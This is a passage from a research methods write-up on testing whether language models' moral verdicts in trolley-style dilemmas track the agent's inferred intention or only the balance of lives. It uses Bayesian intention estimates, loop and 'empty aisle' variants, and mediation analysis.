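The last step is to compare three versions of the formula, with lives only, intention only and both, on stories that were not used to fit them. The researcher should hold out whole cover stories, because a forklift story with five workers is a weak test of a formula fitted to the same story with two. A harder test is to fit the formula to one kind of layout and predict the answers for another.

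### Why the original layouts are not enough

The 11 layouts from 2015 would make a poor test of these three versions, because intention and lives vary together when only strangers are on the tracks. The table uses the fitted prior, with exponential noise and no penalty for acting. Its last column comes from a rule that depends only on the balance of lives, with a slope and starting point chosen to imitate the mixed formula.

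| People saved and killed | Balance of lives | Probability of harmful intent | Approval, mixed formula | Approval, lives-only imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 saved, 1 killed | 4 | 8% | 81% | 85% |
| 2 saved, 1 killed | 1 | 12% | 73% | 67% |
| 1 saved, 1 killed | 0 | 19% | 65% | 59% |
| 1 saved, 2 killed | -1 | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 saved, 5 killed | -4 | 49% | 22% | 26% |

The correlation between the balance of lives and the probability of harmful intent is -0.95, and the imitation is off by at most about 6 points. A language model whose answers did not depend on anyone's intention could therefore appear to have a weight of 0.8.

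The stories about the agent's brother help test whether the language model's answers depend on intention, but less than they seem to. A rule that ignored intention and counted a brother as several people could also explain the answers.

### Adding loop versions

Loop stories let the researcher change the role of the harm without changing the number of deaths. Each cover story needs a loop version and a boulder version for each number of people saved. The lives-only formula predicts the same approval for both versions, while the mixed formula predicts far less approval for the loop version if the hit counts as intended harm.

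Changing the number of people in danger also tests whether the effects of intention and lives add together. With 50 people in danger instead of five, the mixed formula predicts that approval will rise by about 5 points in both the boulder and loop versions, while the intention-only formula predicts no rise in either. Someone who thinks it is never permissible to use a person would approve more often in the boulder version but not in the loop.

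Because of the problem of closeness, the researcher should ask one question about whether the agent intended the hit and another about whether the agent intended the death. The fit should also estimate separate weights for using a person as a means and for malice. The loop case involves no malice, so estimating the malice weight requires a different kind of scenario.

### A harmless option that the agent passes over

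Suppose the warehouse supervisor has three choices. The forklift can continue toward the five workers, turn into an aisle where it will kill one worker, or turn into an empty aisle where it will hurt nobody. Both turns are equally easy, and the supervisor knows which aisle is empty. The supervisor sends the forklift into the aisle with the one worker.

Assume that 5% of supervisors want that worker dead and that 95% of them would choose the occupied aisle. Of the benevolent supervisors, only 5% would choose it, perhaps in a panic. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this supervisor intended harm is:

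(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.0475 / 0.095 = 50%

Without the empty aisle, nearly all benevolent supervisors would choose the occupied aisle too. If 95% of them would, the probability of harmful intent stays at 5%. In both stories one worker dies and five live, but the evidence about the supervisor's motive is very different. The table compares the three formulas' predictions, using the 2015 slopes and weights.

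| Story | Probability of harmful intent | Lives only | Intention only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No empty aisle | 5% | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| Empty aisle passed over | 50% | 77% | 20% | 31% |

The mixed formula predicts a drop of more than 50 points, enough to detect even in a fairly small study. The "evitable" stories of Fränken and colleagues are similar but weaker. Noor could have avoided the harm only by giving up the renovation, whereas the supervisor could have saved the five without killing anyone.

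Language models respond to extra options when they make the choice themselves. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed alternative to two-option dilemmas. Some closed models chose the compromise about half the time or more. The study did not test how models judge a person who ignores such an option.

A serious objection to this test is that the empty aisle also makes the death unnecessary. Someone who compares an act's result with the best available result would therefore condemn the supervisor without considering motives. The traditional conditions of double effect also require an agent to avoid the bad effect if there is another way to get the good one. A second comparison can address this objection by removing the empty aisle and giving the supervisor a long-standing grudge against the one worker. If the grudge raises the prior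 probability of harmful intent to 50%, the formula again predicts 31% approval, but there is now no better option. If a model's answers condemn the supervisor in the empty-aisle case but not in the grudge case, they probably depend on the death being unnecessary.

The 50% figure also depends on how often benevolent supervisors would make the mistake. The probability of harmful intent is 83% if only 1% of them would, and 20% if 20% would. An observer who thinks that people rarely make mistakes should therefore assign a higher probability to harmful intent. Language models may make this assumption. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict people's choices between gambles, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the best average payoff, while people's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48.

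A strong presumption of innocence has the opposite effect. With the prior of about one in 900 needed to match the answers that Levine and colleagues collected, passing over the empty aisle would raise the probability of harmful intent to only 2%. Recent Claude models also attribute less hostility than people do. The researcher should therefore measure the probability of harmful intent that each model infers from the supervisor's choice, rather than assume it is 50%.

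### What mediation analysis can add

Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. For double effect, it first measures how much the intention rating rises when the harm is a means rather than a side effect. It then compares stories where the harm has the same role and measures how much the permissibility rating changes with each additional point on the intention rating. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect.

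In the OffTheRails experiment, people rated intention 0.19 points higher and permissibility 0.09 points lower when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect. If permissibility falls by 0.3 points for each additional point of intention, the indirect effect through intention is 0.19 × -0.3, or about -0.06, which is about two thirds of the total effect. Cushman and Young used this kind of reasoning in their study of people.

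But the 0.3 is a correlation. If a phrase such as "heavy object" made a model both condemn the agent and attribute more intention, mediation analysis would find an indirect effect even if the attributed intention had no effect on the verdict. When the two questions are asked in separate conversations, the model's answer about intention cannot influence its verdict. The analysis can show only that the model tends to condemn the agent in the stories where it infers intention.

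Changing the intention directly would give better evidence. A researcher can state the intention in the story, as Levine and colleagues did, or shift the model's internal representation of it, as Yu and colleagues did with deliberate action. The copying technique in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* could help locate the components involved, since it was used to find components that affected moral answers in all 14 models.

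A close fit cannot replace such evidence, because the Bayesian model could fit the answers of a language model that had memorised the usual objection to the loop case as well as those of one that inferred an intention. Murthy and colleagues similarly say of their own method that the goals that explain people's speech may not be the ones that best describe a language model. The weight might also vary with the stakes. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, found that people relied less on general rules when the stakes were higher, with mixed evidence for the same shift in language models. A weight fitted to deaths may therefore not apply to harms like a closed park.

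### What each result would mean

The loop and the empty aisle test different things, so the combination of results matters more than the overall fit. The table applies only if the model answers the factual questions correctly.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Approval is the same in every story with the same deaths | The model counts lives |
| Approval falls for the loop, and the model says the agent intended the hit | The verdict fits double effect |
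| Approval falls for the loop, but the model denies that the agent intended the hit | The model objects to the causal role of the harm or to the wording |
| Approval falls for the empty aisle and the grudge, but not for the loop | The model objects to malice, but not to using someone |
| Approval falls for the empty aisle only | The model objects to unnecessary deaths |
| Intention answers change, but approval does not | The model infers intention and treats it as irrelevant to permissibility |

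The last result would not be a failure by Thomson's standard. A model that rejects nearly every story fits none of these rows, because its approval is already too low to drop much further. The researcher would then need stories with milder harms, or a rating scale fine enough to show when the model rates one forbidden act as worse than another.
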